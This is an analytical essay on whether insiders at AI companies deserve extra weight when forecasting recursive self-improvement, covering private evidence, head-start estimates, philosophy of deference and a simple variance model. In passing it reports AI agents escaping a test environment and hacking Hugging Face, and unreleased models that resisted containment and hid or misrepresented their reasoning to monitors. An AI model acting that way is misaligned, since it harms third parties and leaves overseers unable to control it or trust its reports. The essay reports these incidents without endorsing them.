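# Access to unreleased models as a reason to trust AI insiders' forecasts of self-improvement

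## What is the argument for deferring to AI insiders?

An AI insider is someone who works at a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and who can use models and see data that the company keeps private. Outsiders, such as academics, officials, journalists and professional forecasters, rely on released models and published information. During 2026 many insiders forecast that AI systems would soon be able to build their own successors. Outsiders can check only part of the case for that forecast because the companies keep some of the evidence private. Judging the forecast therefore depends partly on how far outsiders should trust the insiders who have seen that evidence.

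### Unreleased models, training curves and self-improvement

An unreleased model has been built, and staff may already be using it, but the public cannot get it. Usually the company is still testing the model and will offer it within weeks or months. Occasionally it decides against general release. In April 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column described one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding security holes in software that Anthropic at first gave only about forty organisations access, so that defenders could prepare.

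Insiders can also watch training curves. Training a large model can take three months or more, and engineers plot its error or test scores against the computing power or time used so far. They can see whether the curve has flattened early, and if it keeps improving at the expected rate, they can estimate how good the finished model will be well before anyone can use it. Outsiders normally get a handful of final scores on the day of release.

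Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some companies use the term for any feedback from AI on improving a model, while others reserve it for AI doing the work fully autonomously. In the loose sense, RSI began years ago. In the same article, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out that developers have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. The dispute about insiders concerns the strict sense. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) adopted that sense and added that "we are not there yet". That summer, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* also found that people still chose the research goals, validated the results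 and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

Self-improvement in the strict sense matters because it would create a feedback loop. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe how AI systems that are good at AI research act as extra researchers, and how this larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. If the loop is strong enough, it leads to what they call an intelligence explosion, in which years of advances take months or less.

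### How the forecasts became public

Computer scientists have theorised about such a loop for decades, but it became a public matter in 2026, largely because the companies started talking about their own progress toward it. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* reports that in February Altman said the company's internal technology was already speeding up its research and that he now expected "a faster takeoff than I originally thought". In June Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" then spread across social media, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In July about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), running on a model that no outsider could use, got out of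 a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Two days after the announcement, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent four months at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence. Members of Congress from both parties joined the national argument that followed.

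Much of what insiders said in these months rested on what they had seen inside their companies. On 2 September, Altman told Axios to "take our word for it" that much more capable models were coming soon (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote, "Based on internal results, I have a strong expectation" that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in an essay that skybrian excerpted on the forum Tildes (*An alien mind*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written in a January essay that from within the company he could "feel the pace of progress". One researcher whom Field (2026) interviewed for *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* attributed the gap between company and academic opinion mostly to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone inside the labs".

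Coxon appealed to another kind of access, to colleagues' private conversations. In the resignation post that Axios quoted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

Journalists have made the argument on the insiders' behalf. On 10 September, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reminded sceptical readers that the big companies work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future models months ahead, so they are often warning about "progress invisible to the public and government". A day earlier, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) made a similar point, that AI leaders and researchers can see the speed of progress better than anyone else, even though they also have the most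 reason to stay in the race.

The companies' private access to key evidence can also be seen as a reason for disclosure rather than deference. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this takes direct evidence from inside companies. Chan and colleagues, a group that includes Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and many academics, agree that much of the needed data exists only there. They recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report it to officials and outside auditors. While disclosure is incomplete, outsiders still have to consider whether to defer to insiders.

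### The employees' statement

The largest collective act by insiders was the open statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), released on 28 July 2026. It says that the world's leading AI companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", that it is hard to predict exactly how much this would accelerate progress, and that there is a real risk of capabilities outrunning anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It adds that competition pushes every company and country not to slow down alone. It asks the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The blogger thezvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the signers are asking to prepare for a possible slowdown, not to start one now.

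A copy of the statement's signature list, captured on 28 July by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The commonly quoted total of 1,224 dates from the next day, and the programmer Simon Willison gave 1,324 in early August. The signers included Pachocki, Amodei, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

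The signatories' seniority was more striking than the share of staff who signed. Using headcounts from LinkedIn, Andrew Trask estimated that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening of 28 July, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google DeepMind (figures reproduced by thezvi). Nobody can tell from a petition what the other employees think, because they may disagree with it, worry about their jobs, or never have read it.

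Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that such strong agreement among staff of rival companies was "a warning that we really ought to pay attention to". But the statement should be treated with care as evidence about self-improvement. Its signers cite no internal result. The sentence about automating research describes what the companies believe, hedged with "could", and a person can support the request without sharing that belief. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed while commenting that the current pace was not yet dangerous. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because any attempt at it should be planned in advance. Thezvi urged even readers who rejected the request to accept that many employees of the major labs expect automated research to accelerate soon. That claim about employees' expectations is well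 supported, but it takes a further argument to show that readers should expect an acceleration too.

### The argument in four premises

None of the people quoted above sets the argument out in full. A fair reconstruction is this:

1. Insiders see evidence that outsiders lack.
2. That evidence bears on whether AI will soon improve itself.
3. Insiders interpret the evidence well.
4. What reaches the public reflects the evidence, and the insiders' reading of it, faithfully.
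5. Therefore outsiders should move their own forecasts toward those of insiders.

The conclusion needs all four premises, so a failure of any one weakens it. If an outsider is 80 per cent confident of each and treats the four doubts as independent, their confidence that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. The doubts are probably not independent, since a culture of enthusiasm inside a company could distort both what staff conclude and what they tell the public. In that case the true figure is somewhat higher, but the argument can still be doubtful even when each premise is fairly safe. If a premise fails, that removes one reason to believe the insiders, but it doesn't show that they are wrong or weaken any public evidence for the forecast.

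Insiders almost certainly see some information that outsiders don't, but it is less clear how much they see and how early. Buck Shlegeris, in Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, thinks company staff no longer learn about capabilities much faster than outsiders do. Access also varies among employees. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* include people who run the training of new models, but also recruiters, a labour economist and an account executive, and a job at an AI company does not by itself give someone access to training curves.

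An unreleased model could be astonishing at mathematics without showing whether AI-driven research would compound. Chan and colleagues say this depends on r, the returns to research effort, which measures whether a fully automated research workforce would grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of new discoveries. If r is below 1, progress fades; at exactly 1, it continues at the same pace; above 1, it accelerates. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. These estimates are very uncertain, and improving them requires data on how companies divide their research spending among staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. A company's private accounts and experiment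 logs are therefore much more relevant to self-improvement than impressive results from trying its next model.

Access to unreleased models does not by itself give insiders the skill to interpret what they see. Several insiders who signed the July statement said they were alarmed partly because progress had surprised them. Matthew Rahtz, who had worked on capability evaluations for three years, called the recent pace "a shock", and Stephanie Chan, also at Google, wrote that she was surprised every few months despite constantly revising her predictions upward. Their comments are good evidence that AI has moved quickly, but poor evidence that seeing it up close produces accurate forecasts, even if their forecasts erred by being too cautious.

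Outsiders also depend on what a company decides to publish, and Chan and colleagues judge current reporting on AI research automation incomplete and uneven. A company that wants investment has reason to exaggerate, but if Coxon is right, some of its senior people understate their fears in public. An outsider who suspects distortion may therefore not know which way to correct for it.

The conclusion also comes in different strengths. To defer is to move one's belief toward another person's because of who they are or what they have seen, without examining the evidence oneself. Suppose an outsider puts the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at 20 per cent and an insider puts it at 60. Under full deference the outsider adopts 60. Under none, the outsider stays at 20 and changes only in response to published evidence. Partial weight lies anywhere between, and one simple way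 to write it is

new forecast = (1 − w) × 20 + w × 60,

where w is the weight given to the insider. A weight of one quarter yields 30 per cent. The weight may reasonably vary with the claim, too. Altman's promise of more capable models soon was the kind of thing a chief executive knows, and it held up quickly: OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next day, and within the week Axios was reporting that a still stronger, unreleased OpenAI model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Pachocki's expectation about recursive self-improvement concerns something that no one, inside or outside, has yet observed.

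### "Let's stop deferring to insiders"

The best-known case for giving insiders no special weight is *Is AI progress slowing down?*, a December 2024 essay by three Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor. For most of the time since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, industry leaders had assured the public that scaling, or building larger models with more data and computing power, would keep producing progress for years. Then three news organisations reported in quick succession that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and probably the most notable proponent of scaling, told Reuters that the field was back in an "age of wonder and discovery". The industry now put its hope in inference scaling, in which a model spends more computation on each answer.

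Narayanan and colleagues thought this about-face was based on very little new information, and took it as a sign that insiders had been guessing all along. They grant that companies know things about unreleased models, but they put the advantage at "at most a few months", because many companies were close to the state of the art and some published their model weights and methods. A few months is minor in a three-year forecast. They add that people overestimate what companies know. Insiders had long hinted at alarming private knowledge, but when whistleblowers came forward, most turned out to rely on the same speculation as everyone else. They make an exception for new facts about safety procedures at OpenAI. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Cal Newport similarly recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway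 self-improvement was months away.

They argue that academia has as much expertise as industry, and that the crude trend extrapolation behind most AI forecasts requires little of it. They add that business and social factors, which engineers tend to neglect, matter at least as much as technical ones, citing years of overoptimism about self-driving cars. They also argue that insiders say what suits them commercially. For example, Sutskever had reason to praise scaling while OpenAI was raising money, and to play it down once he was running a start-up with far less capital.

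The 2024 reversal supports the essay's conclusion less than it seems to. The authors saw no reason to doubt that companies had trained larger models and held them back. If so, insiders had relevant evidence that outsiders lacked, and for some time the public kept hearing that scaling was on course. The authors suggest that the story changed when it did because companies find it easier to admit problems once one of them has, and because OpenAI's new reasoning model, o1, let them save face. On that account, the main failure was in what the companies told the public, and an outsider with a truthful informant inside one of them would have benefited from listening.

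Progress since then has supported the paper's warning, based on public information, that it was premature to declare scaling dead. The paper also doubted how far reasoning models could go. Those doubts look weaker now that an OpenAI model has solved a Millennium Prize problem, and the insiders who expected rapid gains look more credible. But this record doesn't settle whether the gains will compound, which is the part of the forecast where insiders most often ask to be trusted.

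## What can company staff see that outsiders cannot, and how early?

Narayanan and colleagues thought insiders were at most a few months ahead. A single figure like that is hard to test because company staff have several kinds of private evidence, which become public after different delays.

### Kinds of private evidence

The most obvious thing staff can see that outsiders cannot is the unreleased model. Staff can set it to work on problems they know well and notice faults that a test score would hide. They can also try versions that outsiders will never get. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saved "snapshots" of the unfinished model and had a "helpful only" version, which lacked the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Some versions stay restricted even after a model is released. In June 2026 Anthropic gave the general public Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards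 block risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity. It kept Claude Mythos 5, the same model with those safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners.

Staff can see from training curves and early tests that a model is likely to be very capable before it is fit to use. Early signs in the training of Mythos Preview suggested that it would be. Anthropic was worried enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours checking whether a model might damage internal systems before letting staff use it widely.

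Companies rarely announce failed experiments, though a failure can change a forecast as much as a success. For example, at least one published scenario of very fast progress relied partly on large gains from scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, thinks OpenAI's staff knew long before outsiders that scaling up this training for agents working on many-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains. An outsider who had known this would have made a less dramatic forecast.

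Knowledge of unpublished methods can also give insiders an advantage. Shlegeris says people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before Google DeepMind published them. These laws describe how best to divide a fixed amount of computing power between model size and training data, and would have helped outsiders predict progress. OpenAI was also secretive at first about using reinforcement learning to improve a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

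Companies also keep logs of how their staff use AI. These can record which tasks researchers hand to agents, how often the agents succeed and how often a person has to step in. OpenAI published some of this data on 6 September 2026, with figures running to the middle of August, so the newest figures were about three weeks old when outsiders received them. But the company chose which figures to release, and outsiders cannot search the logs for the rest.

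Staff can see furthest ahead through plans for computing power. They may know the size and start date of a training run months before it begins, and news of a delay or cancellation is useful too. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that a large run had restarted on 28 August. Anyone planning around the pace of AI would have wanted to know about both decisions when the company made them.

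### Predicting a large model from small ones

An engineer who knows how much computing power a future run will use can estimate the finished model's error before the run starts. Suppose a team trains three small models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power, and measures how badly each one predicts the next word in text it has not seen. The errors are 3.70, 3.30 and 2.98. The first tenfold increase in computing power cut the error by 0.40 and the second cut it by 0.32, which is four-fifths as much. If every further tenfold increase brings four-fifths of the previous gain, the next two will cut the error by about 0.26 and 0.20. A model that uses 10,000 units should therefore finish at about 2.52. The same curve as a formula is

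error = 1.7 + 2.0 × C^(−0.097),

where C is the computing power. The 1.7 is a floor, since no model can fully predict what people will write next.

The three small runs used 111 units in total, about 1 per cent of what the large one used. These numbers are invented, and real curves are messier, but this kind of knowledge lets insiders speak confidently about models nobody has used.

However, the prediction is about error, while forecasts of self-improvement are about abilities. An error of 2.52 is an average over a huge amount of text, most of which has nothing to do with designing experiments or finding security holes. Steady progress can also produce sudden changes in what a model can finish. If a task has 20 steps and all of them must go right, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes the task about 1 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step it succeeds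 36 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 82 per cent. An engineer who knew the future error exactly would still have to guess how reliable the model would be at each step. Later stages of training, and the amount of computation the model may use on each answer, also change its abilities.

In January 2025, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from the model evaluation group METR, urged companies to improve their forecasts of future models' capabilities and to test for dangerous capabilities earlier. The companies' experience in 2026 suggests that they still learn what a model can do by testing it more than by forecasting. OpenAI was running reinforcement learning on models of the GPT-6 Astra class by 20 July, but it did not have preliminary evidence until 7 August that Astra might have reached "Critical" cyber capability, the level at which a model can find and exploit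 unknown flaws in many well-protected systems on its own. Anthropic admitted that, late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it had found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. Curves can therefore give staff good grounds for expecting the next model to be better, but much weaker grounds for saying that it will be able to run a research programme.

### Four dated cases

The length of the head start depends on which two events mark its start and end. The dates below for GPT-4 and o1 come from Shlegeris, and the dates for the two 2026 models come from the companies.

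| Model | What insiders had | What outsiders got | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | A model that had finished pretraining, about August 2022 | Release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | The research project known as Q*, by November 2023 | Release, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, from 24 February 2026 | Evaluation results, 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Training runs, by 20 July 2026 | Release to selected organisations, 3 September 2026 | At least 6 weeks |

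GPT-4 is the clearest case of company staff knowing what a model could do long before outsiders did. By the end of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text), OpenAI had a system that Shlegeris describes as qualitatively more intelligent than one might have expected. Outsiders would have revised their forecasts if they had known this in the autumn of 2022.

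The ten months for o1 instead measure how long OpenAI kept a research direction to itself, from November 2023, the earliest date at which Shlegeris can place the project, to the release of a finished product. This does not show that a model as good as o1 existed in November 2023, and for some of that time even the researchers may not have known how well the method would work.

For Mythos Preview, Shlegeris gives a gap of one month between internal deployment and publication, but Anthropic's own dates make it six weeks. Anyone who had followed the training had a longer lead. Some outsiders also had early access. According to the forum post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, many of Anthropic's launch partners, a group that included Apple, Google and Microsoft, had used the model for several weeks before the announcement. Everyone else received only a long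 document about the model on 7 April. The general public could first try a model of that class when Fable 5 came out in June, about three and a half months after Anthropic's staff had started using Mythos Preview.

The start of staff access is hardest to determine for Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company began with restricted internal use and then made Astra more widely available to its staff as a coding agent. The training runs show that some employees knew of the model at least six weeks before release, but most of those who used it probably had it for less time. On 3 September, OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

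Yet the public learned the most alarming fact about Astra almost at once. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared on 7 August, the date OpenAI gives for its preliminary evidence, though staff may have had suspicions earlier. For nearly four weeks, outsiders knew that an unusually dangerous model existed but could not use it or check the finding.

### A crystal ball that sees 2.5 months ahead

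Shlegeris estimates the insiders' advantage in months. His median guess is that joining a leading AI company and seeing what its employees normally see would be as useful to him as having now everything he would otherwise know 2.5 months from now. The company staff he asked gave similar answers, but he has not run a proper survey and says he is not very sure of the figure.

The 2.5-month figure expresses how useful an employee's inside knowledge is, not an actual view of the future. An employee learns a lot about one company and perhaps nothing new about the others, whereas someone who could see 2.5 months ahead would learn a little about everything, including what rival companies were about to do.

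An insider's advantage also depends on how much the outsider already knows. Shlegeris hears rumours, talks to company researchers constantly and sometimes receives what look like leaks. He thinks that becoming a technical employee would close more than half of the remaining gap between someone like him and a company's chief executive. A professor or an official without such contacts would probably gain more foresight from the same job.

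He divides the private knowledge into three areas. He most values knowledge of safety work and corporate attitudes, which includes how companies train a model to behave well, what goes wrong, and whether managers could be trusted to respond sensibly to evidence that a model was pursuing its own goals. Some employees he knows have moderately changed their views of the danger because of such information, while others say it made little difference. He ranks knowledge of what models can do second. He thinks staff now have little head start there, because competition pushes companies to release models soon after testing them. He ranks algorithms and model designs last, because he doubts that companies have many important technical secrets and thinks few of those they have matter for safety.

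His criterion is usefulness for "making AI go well", which is different from accuracy in forecasting. Knowing how a company shapes a model's character could be invaluable to a safety researcher but almost useless for predicting when AI will start to build its own successors. His three areas also leave out plans for computing power and logs of AI-assisted research, two of the things a forecaster of self-improvement would most want to see, and he sets aside the advantage of having the newest models to work with. The 2.5-month figure therefore can't be used to estimate how far ahead insiders' forecasts are, since it could be too high or too low.

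One commenter on the estimate thought it undervalued learning by doing, because someone who could passively read every document inside a company would still gain less than someone who could run experiments there. Another suggested that employment can make people understand less, because staff who are sure their company holds the secret to some capability may ignore outside work on it, much as established firms have often known about a start-up and dismissed it. A reader also questioned how secret the training of models' characters is, since OpenAI and Anthropic both write about it.

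The point about learning by doing seems right to me in one respect at least, and it cuts two ways.

Researchers learn which results to distrust by running experiments, and outsiders can't learn this from a leaked document. That experience also makes their own company's methods the most vivid evidence they have, whatever rivals may be doing.

### How long methods stay secret

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and study, offer a rough check on Shlegeris's claim that companies have few technical secrets. If an open model matches the best closed models of four months ago, its developers have found some way to reproduce that performance within four months.

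The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index of general capability. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had put the lag at about three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a longer lag for cybersecurity, six to seven months as of October 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months for a model released in June, down from the six to ten months it had measured for earlier models. The general lag has grown slightly while AISI's measure of the cybersecurity lag has shrunk, so there is no clear overall trend.

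These figures are a flawed measure of secrecy, and the flaws bias them in opposite directions. Open-weight developers usually have less computing power, so they may understand a method and still be unable to match the result. But many of them train on the answers of closed models, a practice called distillation, which lets them copy an ability without discovering how the original company produced it. One commenter on Shlegeris's post added that open models may look better than they are because test questions have leaked into their training data.

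Epoch compares released models, so its lag also leaves out any time a closed model spent in private use. With a lag of four months and a private period of six weeks, an insider would have seen a given level of performance about five and a half months before anyone could download a model that matched it. That is a long time in a field this fast, but the gap would be far longer if a company had kept a decisive method to itself for years.

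### What insiders do not see

Working at one company doesn't give staff access to other companies' unreleased models. An Anthropic researcher has to wait for news of OpenAI's next model like everyone else. Shlegeris says, however, that some companies are good at tracking rumours about their rivals, and that he often hears gossip about one company from friends at another. The lack of access matters for forecasts of self-improvement because the first company to automate its research might not be the one where a particular insider works.

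Companies also restrict sensitive projects to the people who need to know, so an engineer may have access to the latest model without knowing what another team has learned about training its successor. Even the company as a whole can be unaware of what its models have done. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not learn that its agents had hacked Hugging Face until a week after it happened.

Insiders have misjudged public events too. The success of ChatGPT in late 2022 seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who built it and knew the model best. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI, while guarding its work on chain-of-thought training, wrongly assumed that its competitors already knew about it.

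### Is the gap widening?

Shlegeris wrote when Mythos Preview was still new and Anthropic had no plans to release it generally. On 24 November that year, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) made a much stronger claim about what companies were holding back. Citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, it reported that both had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. According to the sources, recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. The sources also said that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them.

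The same sources said staff were debating whether to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only internally, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Neither company denied having stronger models. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

The report has so many sources that it is hard to dismiss as the opinion of a few disgruntled employees. Unreleased models had also produced mathematical proofs that outsiders could examine. But Mills doesn't give the models' test scores or say when the companies finished training them or when staff began using them. "Far more powerful" could describe a model that is one ordinary generation ahead or something without precedent. The sources are anonymous, some of them worked outside the two companies, and people who are alarmed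 have more reason to talk to a reporter than their contented colleagues do. Mills also reports that the internal models had not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. The article is good evidence that a large gap existed in November, but it gives little basis for estimating how long that gap would last.

The gap in ability between a company's internal and public models can widen while its head start stays the same length. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's released models gained about 8 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. That is roughly one point a month, so a six-week head start means a gap of about 1.5 points. If progress became three times as fast, the gap would be 4.5 points. Employees could then truthfully say that the internal model was much further ahead than before, even though the public would still get it six weeks later.

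Company staff's head start over outsiders shows no sign of lengthening in the dated cases up to September 2026. OpenAI could take seven months after pretraining to release GPT-4 because nobody else had a comparable model. By 2026 it had close competitors, and a company that holds back a finished model loses sales to them. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote on 5 September that Astra had "probably" been the company's biggest competitive advantage before it was generally available. In the same post, reproduced in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), he said the model had allowed the team to bring some plans forward by six months. This is a self-report from someone promoting a product that had come out two days earlier. But if it is even partly true, OpenAI gave up a considerable private advantage within weeks.

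The company kept its lead, however, since it was using the stronger model behind its Millennium Prize proof within days of Astra's release. A second unreleased model had already come to light by accident. MacRumors (2026) notes that one of the models behind the Hugging Face hack in July was a "more capable pre-release model" that was not Astra. Outsiders who receive a new model may therefore be seeing one that staff have already begun to replace. For Liberty, the important question is whether a private lead compounds faster than it spreads.

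A safety hold can lengthen insiders' head start if the company withholds a finished model, but not if it pauses training, because then insiders wait longer too. The delay to Astra involved both kinds of hold. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the company first paused everything after the Hugging Face incident, then took extra time to make the launch safe. OpenAI also now requires a model to pass alignment tests before staff can use it, which slightly shortens their lead.

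Staff can still learn from other models when one is put on hold. In the week after OpenAI tightened security around Astra on 7 August, the computing power it gave to Astra-class work fell by 59 per cent. OpenAI reported that other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power, so researchers presumably went on gathering results that the public could not see.

Disclosure rules could shorten the head start even if companies don't release their models. Anthropic's safety policy requires it to publish a discussion of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. But as *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* points out, the policy sets no deadline for making that determination, so the 30 days may start late. California's SB-53 requires companies to report to the state's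 emergency office every three months on the risks of models they use internally. That still allows a delay about twice as long as the six weeks between Mythos Preview's internal deployment and its public announcement.

Competition will keep the insiders' head start short only while the leading companies remain close together. Shlegeris expects the pressure to release models to weaken if one company's AI speeds up its research enough to put it clearly ahead. That company could keep its best model for its own researchers and sell the public a weaker one, and outsiders might stop hearing the gossip they now rely on. If this is right, the insiders' head start would be longest just as their forecast of self-improvement began to come true.

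## How far should a few months' head start move a long-range forecast?

Insiders learn most things about AI a few months before outsiders do, and Shlegeris thought an employee's knowledge gave them about 2.5 months of foresight. Forecasts of self-improvement often look several years ahead. Whether a few months matter much to such forecasts depends on what kind of advantage they give.

### More evidence or better judgement

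Ned Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, distinguishes two reasons for deferring to an expert. The expert may have more evidence, or may be better at working out what the evidence supports. A good weather forecaster has both advantages, but a person can have one without the other. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines a forecaster who has plenty of meteorological data but is drunk. Nobody should simply adopt that person's forecast, even though the data are good.

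Access to unreleased models is a reason to defer only to an insider's evidence. An engineer who joins a company on Monday can read its experiment logs on Tuesday, but is no better at interpreting them than the week before. Suppose the company gave the same logs to a capable outside forecaster. If the forecaster then agreed with the insider, the two had disagreed only because the forecaster lacked information, and people without the logs would have been wise to defer to the insider. If the forecaster still disagreed, the insider's access would no longer be a reason to prefer the insider's view. Deference based on access should therefore end once a company publishes what its staff have seen.

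Outsiders may also know things that insiders don't. In another of Elga's examples, the forecaster thinks rain very unlikely, but you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You should then believe what the forecaster would believe if told about the seeding. In symbols, where H is the event, P is your probability, P′ is the forecaster's and X is your extra information,

P(H | the forecaster has P′) = P′(H | X).

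An economist who knows that a shortage of electrical equipment will delay new data centres should estimate what an insider would predict after hearing about the shortage, rather than copy the insider's forecast.

Even this rule assumes complete trust in the other person's judgement, which Elga thinks is rarely reasonable. If the forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants, Elga would conclude that the forecaster was crazy. An insider's extreme forecast can likewise lower an outsider's trust in the insider's judgement, whatever the insider has seen.

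### Goldman's tests

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He compares the layperson to a juror, who did not see the crime but can find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Working on the right project at an AI company is good evidence that a person was "at the scene". To judge how well the person sees, Goldman offers five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their past record.

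Secrecy makes it hard to judge the experts by their arguments. Goldman thinks that even a layperson who can't follow the details may notice when one expert keeps rebutting the other and never gets an answer. But a sceptic can't rebut an experiment that a company hasn't described, so an insider may seem to win only because the opponent has nothing to inspect. Goldman's laypeople are limited by their lack of training, but here even a professor of machine learning is about as badly placed as anyone else to assess the unpublished result.

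Credentials don't add much reason to trust an insider's forecast. They can show that the insider knows how to train a model, but forecasting a whole field is a different skill. The people best able to judge an insider's reading of private data are mostly their colleagues.

As for interests, Goldman cites a 1999 comparison by Friedberg and colleagues of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Readers could at least examine the methods of those studies. An insider who describes private results can pick the most encouraging or most frightening ones, and outsiders can't see the rest.

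Goldman suggests that track records may be a layperson's best evidence for judging experts, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Outsiders can likewise check claims about an unreleased model once the company releases it. An insider who repeatedly described models correctly before release would show that they had access and honestly reported what they saw. However, this would be weak evidence that they can forecast three years ahead, because describing a model that already exists takes hardly any forecasting.

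### A forecast three years ahead

A simple model gives a sense of how much a head start is worth. Suppose an index of AI capability rises by an average of μ points a month, and everyone knows μ. Each month also brings a random shock with variance σ², as research goes better or worse than usual. The shocks follow a bell curve, and those in different months are independent. An outsider who forecasts the index h months ahead is uncertain about h months of shocks:

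outsider's variance = hσ².

An insider with a head start of k months has already seen k of them:

insider's variance = (h − k)σ².

For a forecast 36 months ahead, a three-month head start removes 3/36 of the variance, or about 8 per cent. The spread of likely outcomes is easier to picture as a standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. It narrows by

1 − √((h − k)/h) = 1 − √(33/36) ≈ 4 per cent.

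If μ and σ are both one point, the outsider expects a gain of 36 points with a standard deviation of 6.0. The insider's standard deviation is 5.7.

This understates the insider's advantage, because in practice nobody knows the true growth rate. Suppose both people estimate it by averaging past months. The last few months then help the insider twice, by showing where the index now stands and by improving the estimate of its growth. With n months of history, the estimated monthly rate has a variance of σ²/n, and a forecaster who projects it h months ahead multiplies any error by h. The total is

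variance = hσ² + h²σ²/n.

An outsider's forecast based on 36 months of history has a variance of 36σ² + 36σ² = 72σ². The insider has 39 months of history and only 33 months left to forecast, which gives a variance of 33σ² + (33²/39)σ², or about 60.9σ². The insider's standard deviation is therefore about 8 per cent smaller, which is twice the earlier reduction but still small.

A head start is worth far more when the forecast is short. The same formulas give these reductions in spread:

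| Forecast | Head start | Growth rate known | Growth rate estimated from 36 months |
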